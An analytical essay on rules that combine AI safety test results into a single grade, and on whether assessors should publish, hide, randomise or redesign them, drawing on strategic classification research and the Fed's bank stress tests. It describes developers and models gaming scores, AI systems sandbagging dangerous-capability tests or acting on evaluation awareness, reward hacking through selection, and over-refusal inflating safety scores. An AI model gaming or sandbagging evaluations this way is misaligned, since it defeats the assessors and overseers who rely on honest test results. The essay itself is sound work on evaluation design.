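# Gaming the rule that combines AI safety scores: publish it, hide it, randomise it or change it?

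## How safety scores are combined and how the rule can be exploited

An AI safety assessment normally consists of many tests, such as how often a model refuses to help build a weapon, how often it misleads its user, and how far it could get with a cyber-attack. Regulators, buyers and journalists want something shorter, so assessors often use a rule to reduce the results to one number, a letter grade or a pass. A developer or an AI system with a stake in the result can then exploit the rule to get a better result without improving safety.

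### The parts of a combining rule

A component is a test result that goes into the total, called the combined score. The combining rule is the formula that turns components into a score or verdict, including its weights and cut-offs. A weight is the amount that one more point on a component adds to the combined score. A cut-off is the value at which the verdict changes, for example from fail to pass. A floor is the minimum a component must reach, regardless of the other components' scores. The assessor sets the rule and applies it to the assessed party, which is a developer or an AI system.

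In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights sets how many points on one measure make up for a lost point on another. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security test for AI agents (models that act through software tools), gives 0.6 to whether the agent prevented harm, 0.2 to whether it recognised the attack and 0.2 to whether it still finished the user's legitimate task. Three extra points for recognising attacks therefore make up for one lost point of harm prevention. Assessors rarely have the data to determine what these ratios should be. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) count 22 weights in the rule for *EmbodiedGovBench*, their test of whether robots stay within their permissions. They acknowledge that they have calibrated none of the weights, and they use equal weighting by default.

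Setting a minimum score for each dimension prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on another. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk systems, sets a separate minimum for every dimension, so a developer cannot offset weak human control with high accuracy.

Grade cut-offs also distort developers' incentives. The index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) gives an A from 80 points, a B from 65 and a C from 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A with 81 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 gets a B with 79, the same grade as DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale with 65. A developer at 79 therefore has a strong reason to look for one more point, while a developer at 70 has almost none.

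### A rule in use: the dashboard for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as carrying "systemic risk". The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with those duties (*AI Act Documents*). The Code prioritises four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard built around these risks, using results from 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (standard test sets). The dashboard does not decide who gets a licence, and its makers say it is not meant to certify anyone. Its rule for combining scores is public, and visitors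 can change the rule and see how the grades change.

The pipeline first gives the model each test item as originally published, but doesn't count the result because the item may have been in the model's training data. It then varies the request in four ways (new wording, a more formal or casual register, a different framing, and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure) and also places the item in a simulated workplace with documents and pressure to comply. Mean scoring averages the scores from all these versions, while worst-case scoring takes only the lowest score for each item, and the dashboard averages those.

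Switching from mean to worst-case scoring lowers each of the 18 models' scores by between about 15 and 37 points and changes their ranking. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, has a mean score of 72.42, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash at 72.31. On worst-case scoring, Llama drops to 35.83 and Qwen to 49.28. Even then, the dashboard takes the worst score only within each item and averages across items, so a model can offset a very bad answer to one request with good answers to others.

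A slider brings in capability, on the reasoning that a badly behaved model is more dangerous the more it can do. If *s* is the safety score, *c* a measure of general capability and *w* the weight that the visitor chooses between 0 and 1, then

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

This is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies its parts instead of adding them. At *w* = 0 only the safety score matters, and at *w* = 1 only the lack of capability does. For *c* the dashboard uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an average safety score of 83.70 and, at its maximum setting, scores 47 on version 4.3 of that index. Its combined score is therefore 83.7 at *w* = 0, 66.6 at *w* = 0.5 and 53 at *w* = 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a much lower safety score, 60.25, but its August release has a capability figure of only 36. On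 those numbers, it scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol once *w* passes about 0.64.

The formula also rewards a model for appearing less capable. For GPT-5.6 Sol at w = 0.5, one more point of safety adds about 0.40 to the combined score, while one point less of measured capability adds about 0.63. Deliberately dropping from 47 to 37 on the capability index would raise the score from 66.6 to 72.6 with no change on any safety test. Developers have a commercial incentive not to do this, since they sell their models partly on such figures, but that incentive would not protect an assessor who used a private capability test.

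The figure *c* is itself a combined score with its own weights. In the version current in June, these ranged from 4% to 20% per test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, the company put more weight on tests whose questions it keeps private, and said this was to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Scores that should be high and scores that should be low

The assessed party wants a high score on a safety test, such as one for refusals or honesty, but a low score on a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could, for example, plan an attack on a power grid. A high score on that kind of test can lead to restrictions, further testing or a delayed release. The typical way to exploit it is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

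The dashboard shows results of both kinds. Its weapons tests include WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weaponisation on which a correct answer counts against the model because it reveals hazardous knowledge. Emmerson and colleagues display the WMDP result but leave it out of the grade. Other assessors use a low-is-good score as their main measure. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour with a weighted checklist for each scenario, and counts the scenario against the model when the checklist score exceeds 0.3.

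A model that refuses every request looks harmless on a safety test and ignorant on a capability test. Emmerson and colleagues note that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on their cyber tests, so they also test whether models answer legitimate security questions. Anthropic's models score 73.3 on offensive cyber risk and 54.6 on answering legitimate questions, while Mistral's score 10.2 and 98.8, and the seven providers in between follow nearly the same inverse order. This test does not count towards the grade either, so the combined score does not reflect how often cautious models refuse legitimate questions. Qin and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should not let a system earn a high score by refusing everything, and the 0.2 weight that Li and colleagues give to finishing the user's task serves the same purpose.

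### Goodhart's law, gaming and improvement

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems aim at it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the idea to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. Strathern later generalised it. The same work describes how AI benchmark scores become weaker measures of ability when developers train on data that contain the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' tastes.

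*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, uses Manheim and Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four kinds. In the regressional kind, every score contains some luck, so picking the top scorer also selects for luck. In the extremal kind, the relation between score and goal holds among ordinary scores but breaks down among very high ones. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Only the adversarial kind requires someone to exploit the measure on purpose.

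Goodhart's law describes a tendency that varies in strength. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews mathematical results for the case where the measure equals the goal plus an error. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme values of the goal, selecting hard on the measure keeps finding good systems. As extreme errors become more common, further selection stops helping and then makes the expected result worse. The outcome therefore depends on how hard anyone selects on the measure and how wrong the test can be at the top of its range.

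Some of the behaviour a rule provokes is welcome. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a student who studies for a test and so raises both knowledge and grade. Gaming, by contrast, means raising the score, or moving it across a cut-off, without the change in safety or capability that the score should reflect. The field of strategic classification studies this difference mathematically, by modelling decision rules whose subjects change their features to get a better decision. In the standard model, the assessor commits to a rule and the subject then picks the response with the largest net benefit.

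Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more in order to get the job has improved if contributing makes people better programmers. If skill leads to contributions but contributing doesn't build skill, the same behaviour is gaming. They define a rule as encouraging improvement when the average true quality of the people subject to it rises after they respond to it.

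Miller and colleagues show that whether a rule encourages improvement depends on how hard each feature is to change, as well as on whether the feature causes the quality being assessed. A rule that looks only at a symptom can still produce improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom also changes its cause. The same applies to a refusal test. A developer might raise the score by teaching the model to recognise harmful intent or by training it to refuse prompts phrased like those in public benchmarks, and will tend to choose the easier method. Miller and colleagues' main theorem shows that anyone who designs a rule that encourages improvement must have solved a non-trivial problem of causal inference in the process.

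One rule can also produce gaming and improvement at once. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models both, and in that model where gaming occurs depends on the rule the assessor deploys. This is a reason to debate which rule to use as well as who may see it.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An assessor scores a model on three components, each from 0 to 100, and passes it if the combined score is at least 70. Costs are in arbitrary units, and the last column is the cost of one point on a component divided by that component's weight.

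| Component | Score | Weight | Cost of one more point | Cost of one more point of combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 60 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Honesty | 60 | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Not sabotaging tasks | 40 | 0.2 | 6 | 30 |

The combined score is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, so the developer needs 14 more points to pass. Each point takes 2 units to gain through refusals, 10 through honesty and 30 through sabotage. The developer can therefore pass with the fewest units by raising the refusals score from 60 to 88, which takes 28 units and leaves the sabotage score at 40. Under strategic classification, a developer who values a pass at more than 28 units will do this.

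Suppose the developer instead worries about sabotage and spends 120 units raising that component from 40 to 60. The combined score reaches only 60, and the model fails. A developer who spent 40 units raising the refusals component to 100 could let the sabotage component fall to 10 and still pass.

If the developer got the 28 points by drilling the model on benchmark phrasing, the pass is clearly gaming. If the model really has become better at refusing harmful requests, that component shows an improvement, but the overall pass can still mislead. A reader who takes "pass" to mean that the model is acceptable on all three counts is mistaken, because the model sabotages tasks exactly as often as before. Such misreadings are likely. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 users about their dashboard, 20 reported understanding what the score represents, but only 10 reported understanding what it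 does not represent.

### Three routes to exploitation

The example treats the assessed party as a single calculating agent. In practice, a model can reach the low-effort pass by three different routes, each with different requirements.

A model may know the scoring rule when it is tested, either because it read the assessor's published method during training or because the task material describes the scoring. To exploit the rule, it would also need to recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and be disposed to act on what it knows. It might then take extra care to refuse when a prompt resembled a refusal benchmark, or answer a dangerous-capability test just badly enough to stay under the cut-off. Researchers have observed both sandbagging and evaluation awareness, though acting on a rule's particular weights is harder than either. Assessors can find it hard to tell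 such a model from a safe one. When Kumarage and colleagues compared two generations of the Chinese GLM models, the share of scenarios that counted against the model fell from 70.53% to 14.45%, and they could not tell how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

Training can produce the same result even if the model doesn't know that a rule exists. Suppose the developer in the worked example trains two versions of the model. One scores 88, 60 and 40 on the three components, and the other scores 62, 62 and 70. Their combined scores are 70 and 63.6. If the developer keeps the higher scorer and builds on it, the version that had largely stopped sabotaging tasks is discarded. The same selection happens in smaller steps when the score is used directly as the training reward. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes the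 pattern as a shift of effort from dimensions that the evaluation leaves out to those it covers. It adds, as a conjecture, a worse case in which a capable system produces work that evaluators find harder to judge, so that the evaluation covers less.

A developer can also exploit the rule knowingly, even if the model itself does nothing to game it. The developer decides which weaknesses to train away, which version to submit, and which results to print. On the dashboard, for example, Llama 3.1 8B is level with Qwen on the mean but trails it by 13 points on the worst case, so Meta could choose to quote only the mean. Emmerson and colleagues note that in developers' own reports, the company usually chooses both the benchmarks and the way of combining them.

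How much secrecy could help depends on the route. A model needs some knowledge of the rule to exploit it at test time. A developer planning next year's training needs to know the weights or guess them from past verdicts. Selection in training needs only the score, so it continues as before if an assessor hides the formula but returns a number for every new version the developer submits.

### Four answers and what divides them

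Those who would publish the rule argue that developers can only fix what they know counts, and that outsiders can only check an assessor whose formula they can see. Those who would keep it secret answer that developers can't put all their effort into the most heavily weighted components if they don't know which ones those are. A third group would publish several possible rules and pick the one that applies at random, so that neglecting any component is risky. A fourth would keep the rule public but change its formula, for instance by adding minimum scores for components, until the easiest way to pass is to improve the weak component.

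Much of this disagreement is about facts, including whether AI systems respond to what they know about their scoring. If they don't, hiding the rule from them gains nothing and prevents outsiders from checking it. If they do, any published method could become training data for the next model. Developers may also tailor their work to the weights, or they may work on safety for other reasons and largely ignore the formula. A final question is how insurers, hospitals and law schools responded when they knew the formulas used to rate them. Their responses are the closest thing to a long-run test of disclosure.

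## The case for publishing the rule in advance

A developer can only work on what it knows will count. In the worked example, the developer that spent 120 units on reducing sabotage failed because sabotage had a weight of just 0.2. If it had seen the weights beforehand, it could have budgeted for refusals as well, or told the assessor that 0.2 was too low.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that the choice of test items and weights determines which capabilities developers invest in next. An assessor who wants more work on sabotage therefore has a reason to announce a high weight for it, since developers can't respond to a weight they don't know about.

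### Checking the assessor

The EU dashboard's formula is public, so anyone can work out that it rewards a model for appearing less capable. If the dashboard showed only final grades, a developer who submitted many versions might still discover the flaw, but the public probably would not.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) does this kind of check systematically. It uses a fixed table of scores to work out how well a given combining rule withstands manipulation by a developer, which requires knowing the rule as well as the scores. It applies this method to one leaderboard with 22 models and 57 subjects and another with 4,507 models and 24 tasks.

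Publishing the rule also lets people contest verdicts. A developer whose model fails can check the arithmetic, dispute a weight or show that correcting a wrong result would change the verdict. A critic who thinks a pass was too generous can do the same. People have wanted this enough to try to uncover a secret rule without permission. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenSCHUFA, a project in which volunteers in Germany donated their data to help reverse-engineer the country's secret credit score. Similar arguments appear in the dispute over the US Federal Reserve's stress tests for banks.

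Companies may also pressure their assessors. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models firms that can spend effort shifting a benchmark's weights towards their own strengths, and in that model the incentive to do so grows with the stakes. Publishing the weights allows rivals and journalists to notice when one changes and ask who benefits, although it won't stop the lobbying and also shows each firm which weight to lobby about.

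These arguments would hold even if publishing the rule made verdicts somewhat less accurate. Work on strategic classification shows that it often does not, although many assessors assume that it does because a public rule is easier to game.

### How a rule can allow for gaming

Ghalme and colleagues set out the standard model, which comes from Hardt and others in 2016. Each subject has features, which here are its component scores, and a true label that records whether it deserves to pass. The interaction has four steps:

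1. The assessor commits to a rule that assigns a pass or a fail to every possible set of features.
2. The subject works out what it would cost to change its features. A pass is worth 1 and a fail −1, so it will pay up to 2 to turn a fail into a pass.
3. The subject makes its best response. If it already passes, or if every passing set of features costs too much to reach, it stays where it is. Otherwise it moves to the cheapest set that passes.
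4. The assessor applies the rule to the changed features. The error is the share of subjects whose verdict differs from their true label.

An assessor who knows the costs can predict step 3 for any rule and so choose the rule that will have the lowest error after everyone has responded.

Suppose there are 100 models, with true safety scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and those scoring 70 or more deserve to pass. Any developer can add up to 10 points to its model's measured score by drilling the model on benchmark phrasing, but gaining more isn't worth it, even for a pass. If the assessor publishes a cut-off of 70, the developers of the ten models from 60 to 69 will drill them until they pass, though they don't deserve to. If the assessor publishes a cut-off of 80 instead, the developers of the models from 70 to 79 will drill them up to 80, the models already at 80 or above will pass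 without drilling, and those below 70 will fall short. Every verdict is then correct, even though the rule is public and ten developers have gamed it.

The drawback is that those ten developers had to pay for drilling that made nothing safer, just to get the verdict they already deserved. But the assessor's accuracy doesn't suffer. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) note in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that, for one class of cost functions, an assessor who can anticipate the responses loses no accuracy to gaming.

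### The price of opacity

If the assessor keeps the cut-off of 80 secret, developers who still want to pass will estimate it from the verdicts they have seen. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error when subjects respond to their estimate of the rule, minus the error when they respond to the rule itself. A positive value means that hiding the rule has made the verdicts worse.

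If developers estimate the cut-off at 79, one point too low, they drill the models from 70 to 78 up to 79 and leave the model already at 79 as it is. All ten models needed to reach 80, so all ten wrongly fail, and the price of opacity is 10 percentage points. An estimate one point too high does much less damage. At 81, only the model at 70 wrongly fails, because its developer gives up on drilling it, while the developer of the model at 80 drills it unnecessarily.

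Subjects who respond to a cut-off gather right beside it, so small misunderstandings of the rule can produce large errors. A developer who understood this would aim a few points above the cut-off. The subjects in Ghalme and colleagues' main experiments instead treat their estimates of the rule as correct, which probably makes secrecy look worse than it would be with cautious developers.

Secrecy can also reduce errors when the rule is badly designed. Suppose the assessor made no allowance for gaming and set the cut-off at 70. If the cut-off is public, ten models that should fail will pass. If it is secret and developers estimate it at 69, all ten fail and there are no errors.

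In this model, hiding the rule can turn passes into fails but never fails into passes, so it improves accuracy only if most of the subjects who lose a pass didn't deserve it. Ghalme and colleagues use this to derive a simple test. Hiding the rule can correct no more mistakes than the published rule makes. So if hiding it changes the verdict for a share of subjects more than twice the published rule's error rate, the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections, and hiding the rule reduces accuracy.

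They also measured how much accuracy is lost by hiding the rule, using 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Simulated applicants adjusted six features, such as available credit, in response to the rule, which they had to infer from a limited number of past decisions when it was hidden. When applicants knew the rule, a rule designed to allow for gaming was about as accurate as an ordinary rule on data that nobody had gamed. When they had to guess it from a few examples, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, and even with 4,096 examples it was about 4 points lower. Accuracy here means agreement with Prosper's own risk rating, not how well the rule predicted repayment.

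The losses also fell unevenly. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the secret rule refused roughly half of the deserving applicants whom the public rule would have approved. Some had tried to improve their features but changed them in the wrong direction, and others had wrongly concluded that they could not get approved. Ghalme and colleagues point out that this hurts people with few connections, because they see fewer decisions. In AI, a secret rule would favour a large company that has submitted dozens of models over a newcomer submitting its first.

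### When the rule changes over time

When assessors revise their rules, subjects may know the old versions but not the current one. Universities, for instance, often publish the previous year's admission cut-offs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an assessor who judges subjects one at a time and revises the rule after mistakes. The subjects can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the past ones. Compared with publishing the current rule, hiding it multiplies the assessor's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1−γ) or by k_in, depending on the circumstances. Here γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when subjects give more weight to older rules, and k_in is the largest number of different profiles that can be altered to look like the same one.

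The symbol γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly subjects forget. If γ is 0.9, the latest past rule counts fully, the one before it counts 0.9 as much, the one before that 0.81, and so on. The factor 1/(1−γ) is then 10, compared with 2 for subjects with a shorter memory (γ = 0.5). The extra mistakes occur because subjects keep adapting to the old rules until their memory of them fades. Even if the assessor finds the right rule after a single error, deserving subjects fail in the meantime.

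The symbol k_in is the largest number of different starting points from which subjects can end up looking the same. If models with 20 different sets of true scores could all be trained to produce one particular set of test results, k_in would be at least 20. This matters because the assessor learns from mistakes. With a public rule, the usual assumption is that a subject that can't pass doesn't change its features, so the assessor sees its true features and can correct the rule. A subject that has to guess the rule may change its features and still fail. The assessor then can't tell which of up to k_in starting points the subject came from, and learns much less.

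Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some cases, but not that both apply in full at once. Their result covers only assessors who don't randomise, and it assumes that some perfect rule exists. The k_in factor can also appear under a public rule if subjects who cannot pass change their features anyway. The delay is therefore the stronger evidence against secrecy. The delay could get worse if subjects learn by trial and error. For two common learning methods, Shao and colleagues construct a case with only two candidate rules in which the assessor never stops making mistakes.

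An assessor who draws the rule at random can still publish the result before subjects respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares this with a setting in which subjects know the odds of each rule but must respond before the draw.

When subjects respond before the rule is drawn, the assessor can make at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule, where Δ is the largest number of alternative sets of features that any subject could move to. If subjects see the drawn rule before they respond, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule grows more slowly than the number of subjects. Ignoring constants and the number of candidate rules, one method makes about 100 extra mistakes over 1,000 subjects and 10,000 over a million, so the rate of extra mistakes falls from 10% to 1%.

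Ahmadi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the subjects from an imagined adversary who chooses which subject comes next. Randomness protects the assessor because the adversary must choose before the draw. Hiding the result of the draw from the subjects only makes their behaviour harder to predict.

This result is of limited use for AI for two reasons. The benefit builds up over thousands of verdicts, while an assessor of frontier models might give a few dozen a year. The faster methods also rely on occasionally passing everyone, so that nobody has a reason to game the rule and the assessor can see the subjects' true features. A lender can approve a few bad loans to get better data, but an assessor can't pass potentially dangerous models for the same purpose.

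### Publishing part of the rule

An assessor can also reveal some facts about a rule and withhold others. A lender might say that it ignores collateral, and an employer might tell candidates which topics the interview will cover. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models subjects who start with beliefs about which rule is in force. The assessor can truthfully eliminate some of the possibilities, and the subjects then act on their updated beliefs.

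In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only subjects at 1.9 or above deserve to pass. A subject gains 1 by passing and loses 1 for each unit it moves along the scale. A public cut-off would have to be 2.9 to keep out undeserving subjects, but the scale stops at 2. With a cut-off of 2, everyone above 1 gains by passing, so only 55% of the verdicts are right.

Now suppose subjects think there is a 90% chance that the cut-off is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. A subject at 1.5 moves up to 1.8 and stops, because moving another 0.2 isn't worth a 10-percentage-point increase in its chance of passing. Only subjects that start above 1.9 find it worthwhile to move to 2, so every verdict is right. Because the subjects already hold these beliefs, the assessor gets these correct verdicts by saying nothing.

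Partial disclosure can also work better than either silence or full publication. In an example from a proof by Cohen and colleagues, subjects who start at 0 or above deserve to pass, and the cut-off is 2/3. Subjects give the true cut-off a 50% chance, and give 25% to each of two others that are far out of reach. If the assessor says nothing, deserving subjects just above 0 don't think it worth trying to pass. If the assessor publishes the cut-off, undeserving subjects just below 0 find it worth trying too. If the assessor truthfully rules out one of the unreachable cut-offs, the probability subjects give the true one rises to two-thirds, and all the deserving subjects try to pass while no undeserving ones do.

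A public cut-off of 1 would have worked equally well in the second case. Partial disclosure is most useful when the assessor can't raise the cut-off far enough, as in the first example. This can easily happen with safety tests. If a model needs a true score of 95 out of 100 to be acceptable and developers can add 10 points by drilling, the right public cut-off would be 105, which is above the maximum score. But partial disclosure requires the assessor to know what developers believe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best disclosure is computationally intractable in general, even for simple cut-offs.

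They also find that, for cut-offs on a single score, full publication gives the fewest wrongful fails of any disclosure policy, while disclosing nothing never gives more wrongful passes than full publication does. An assessor who minds both errors equally often has good reason to publish, but one who thinks approving one dangerous model is far worse than holding back several safe ones has a reason to disclose less.

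### If the assessor doesn't know the costs

The cut-off of 80 worked only because the assessor knew that drilling could add exactly 10 points. If drilling can add 15, models that would score 65 to 69 without it pass wrongly. If it can add only 5, models that would score 70 to 74 without it fail wrongly. With one score, slightly misjudging how much drilling can add leads to a modest number of errors.

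A combined score is more fragile, because the assessor has to know how much it costs to improve each component relative to the others. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that if the assumed relative costs are wrong at all, a rule that looks perfect will do no better than chance on some populations once it is in use. They constructed those populations as a worst case, so real assessors should usually do better. But an ordinary mistake could still matter. In the worked example, if a new training method halves the cost of improving refusals, the 28 units that raised the refusal score by 14 points would raise it by about 21.

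Other researchers let the assessor learn the costs by publishing a series of rules and watching the responses. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld object that this doesn't guarantee a good result in any single round, and that in some fields even one bad round is unacceptable. They propose that the assessor list all plausible costs and choose the rule whose worst result across the list is least bad. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) suggests the same approach for an assessor who has only a rough estimate of the costs.

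The best cut-off depends on which errors the assessor wants to avoid. Suppose drilling could add anything from 5 to 15 points. An assessor who thinks passing an undeserving model is as bad as failing an acceptable one should keep the cut-off at 80, where at most five verdicts are wrong. An assessor who wants no undeserving model to pass must set it at 85, but ten acceptable models will then fail if drilling adds only 5 points.

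Assessors could instead try to measure the costs. Haupt and colleagues did this for general capability tests, using a family of small language models given different amounts of each type of training. They estimated how much each type raised the chance of a correct answer on each test item, then converted this into dollars. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half of the items. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, was cheapest for a third, and more pretraining on general text was cheapest for 14%.

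This shows that an outsider can estimate such costs when a developer releases many versions of a model and the price of training is known. But the items tested knowledge, mathematics and common sense, in models with 4 billion parameters. An assessor can't work out from these results how much a leading company would have to spend to raise a refusal score, and the company will know far more about that.

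Even with good estimates, it isn't obvious what to do with them. In the simplest version of Haupt and colleagues' model, the best published weight for a component is

v = xw / (x + rs)

where *w* is the component's value to society, *x* is how easily developers can improve it, *s* is how noisy its measurement is, and *r* is how much developers dislike risk. If *x* equals *rs*, the component should get half of its social value as its weight, and if *x* is three times as large, three-quarters. Easily improved components therefore deserve more weight. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld reach the opposite conclusion, that a rule should be less sensitive to features that are cheap to change.

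The two results differ because Haupt and colleagues count every higher score as a real improvement, while Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld count every change as gaming. An assessor who publishes weights for a refusal test has to know how easy it is to raise the score, and whether an easy gain would be a real improvement or gaming.

Raising scores by drilling is also easier for some companies than for others. If one developer can add 5 points this way and another can add 15, no single cut-off is right for both. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers with different strengths and finds that facing the same evaluation can push them all to invest in the same capabilities. By the same logic, a public safety rule could leave every developer's models weak on the same low-weighted component.

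An assessor can publish the weights and cut-offs but keep the test questions private, which makes drilling harder. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* includes a version of its model in which the assessor spends resources to make gaming harder. However, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates developers, users and other groups and finds that private test questions don't always narrow the gap between a model's benchmark score and how satisfied its users are.

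Publication is hardest to defend for dangerous-capability tests, because a model can look less capable just by giving wrong answers, with almost no penalty. If models can lower their scores as far as necessary without penalty, no cut-off can separate the harmless ones from those that are sandbagging, however well the assessor anticipates their response. Secrecy does little to solve this, since a sandbagging model can score very low without knowing the cut-off. Hiding the cut-off would only make it harder for the model to score just below it, where the result would look less suspicious.

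On tests where a high score is good, an assessor who hides the rule while unsure how much drilling raises scores must also guess what developers believe the rule to be. Suppose again that the cut-off is 80, but that drilling adds 15 points rather than the 10 the assessor expected. If the cut-off is public, five unsafe models pass. If it is secret and developers estimate it at 79, those five fail, but so do ten acceptable models. Secrecy doubles the number of errors in this case, but an assessor who fears catastrophic misuse might still prefer it as long as developers keep guessing wrong.

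## The case for keeping the rule secret

Hiding the combining rule prevents outside scrutiny and may also lead the assessor to wrong verdicts, but developers and models can't optimise for weights they don't know. American banks and their regulators have argued for a decade about whether the same trade-off is worthwhile for a test that helps decide how much capital each large bank must hold.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

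The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, regularly tests whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. Tarullo (2016), then a Fed governor, described the procedure in *Next Steps in the Evolution of Stress Testing*. Banks give the Fed detailed data on their loans, securities and trading positions. The Fed writes a hypothetical crisis, uses its own models to project each bank's losses and capital over nine quarters, and publishes the results. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, measured here as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

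Since 2020 the result has helped set each bank's capital requirement. If the models project that a bank's capital ratio would fall from 13% to 8%, the bank must hold about 5 percentage points of capital on top of its other minimums, plus an allowance for dividends. A bank with a smaller projected fall can pay its shareholders more. The models work like a combining rule because their coefficients determine how much each type of loan adds to the projected loss.

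*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) quotes the same speech, in which Tarullo argued that full disclosure would let banks tune their portfolios to the models and take risks where the test measures them badly. Suppose the Fed's model projects a 4% loss on hotel loans, while a bank's own records point to 9%. A bank that knows the Fed's figure can lower its projected loss while increasing its real risk by moving money into hotel loans from safer loans on which the model projects a 5% loss.

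Randall Guynn, who headed the financial institutions group at the law firm Davis Polk, thought this fear too vague to justify secrecy. In *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency* (Guynn, 2019), he argued that much of what people call gaming is indistinguishable from compliance. If the speed limit is 75 and drivers average 74.9, they are obeying the law. The comparison works for speed because the law limits speed itself. But a projected loss is only an estimate of the loss that matters, and the bank with the hotel loans has lowered the estimate without reducing that loss.

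Guynn accepts that banks might change their results without changing their risks, but would ban specific tricks and penalise banks that use them. This could work against a bank that buys protection just before the test date and drops it just afterwards, because the trades leave a record, but it is harder to ban lending to hotels. Similarly, in AI, an auditor with access to a developer's training data could find copies of benchmark questions and penalise the developer for using them, but a developer that spends its whole safety budget on the most heavily weighted component has broken no rule.

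The two sides also disagree about what a bank does when the Fed's model is more lenient than its own. Guynn expects a rational bank to follow whichever model is stricter, provided that its risk officers trust their own figures and supervisors reward caution. On that view, publishing the models could make banks crowd only into low-risk assets. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, predicts in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks will instead shift towards riskier assets wherever the disclosed models underestimate the danger. He also expects banks to use temporary hedges that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis.

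Which of them is right depends on whether the capital requirement or the bank's own caution limits its risk-taking more tightly. If the capital requirement does, the bank has a reason to look for mistakes in the official model. Otherwise, a lenient model changes little. Developers probably differ in the same way. One that launches as soon as the assessor allows it has a lot to gain from an assessor's blind spot, while one that holds back a model on the basis of its own tests has little to gain.

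### How the Fed came to publish its models

In 2019 the Fed began to disclose some equations and key variables and to show how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it kept the full models secret. Banks kept complaining that even careful preparation could end in an unexpected and costly result. In December 2024 the Fed said it would propose opening the models and the crisis scenarios to public comment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The industry also sued the Fed over the tests in 2024, according to Schroeder's *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* (2026).

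The Fed's board voted for the proposal in October 2025, with only Barr dissenting. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, welcomed the changes but regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to get them. She complained that the tests had given banks little information, erratic requirements from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal.

In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) on the Fed's staff had warned the board that disclosure could lead to a "model monoculture", in which every bank sees risk through the Fed's models. They also warned that it could delay important changes to the models while risks built up in areas where the test was lenient. They weighed these drawbacks against greater public accountability, corrections from academics and analysts, better planning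 by banks, and investors who could judge a bank's risks more accurately.

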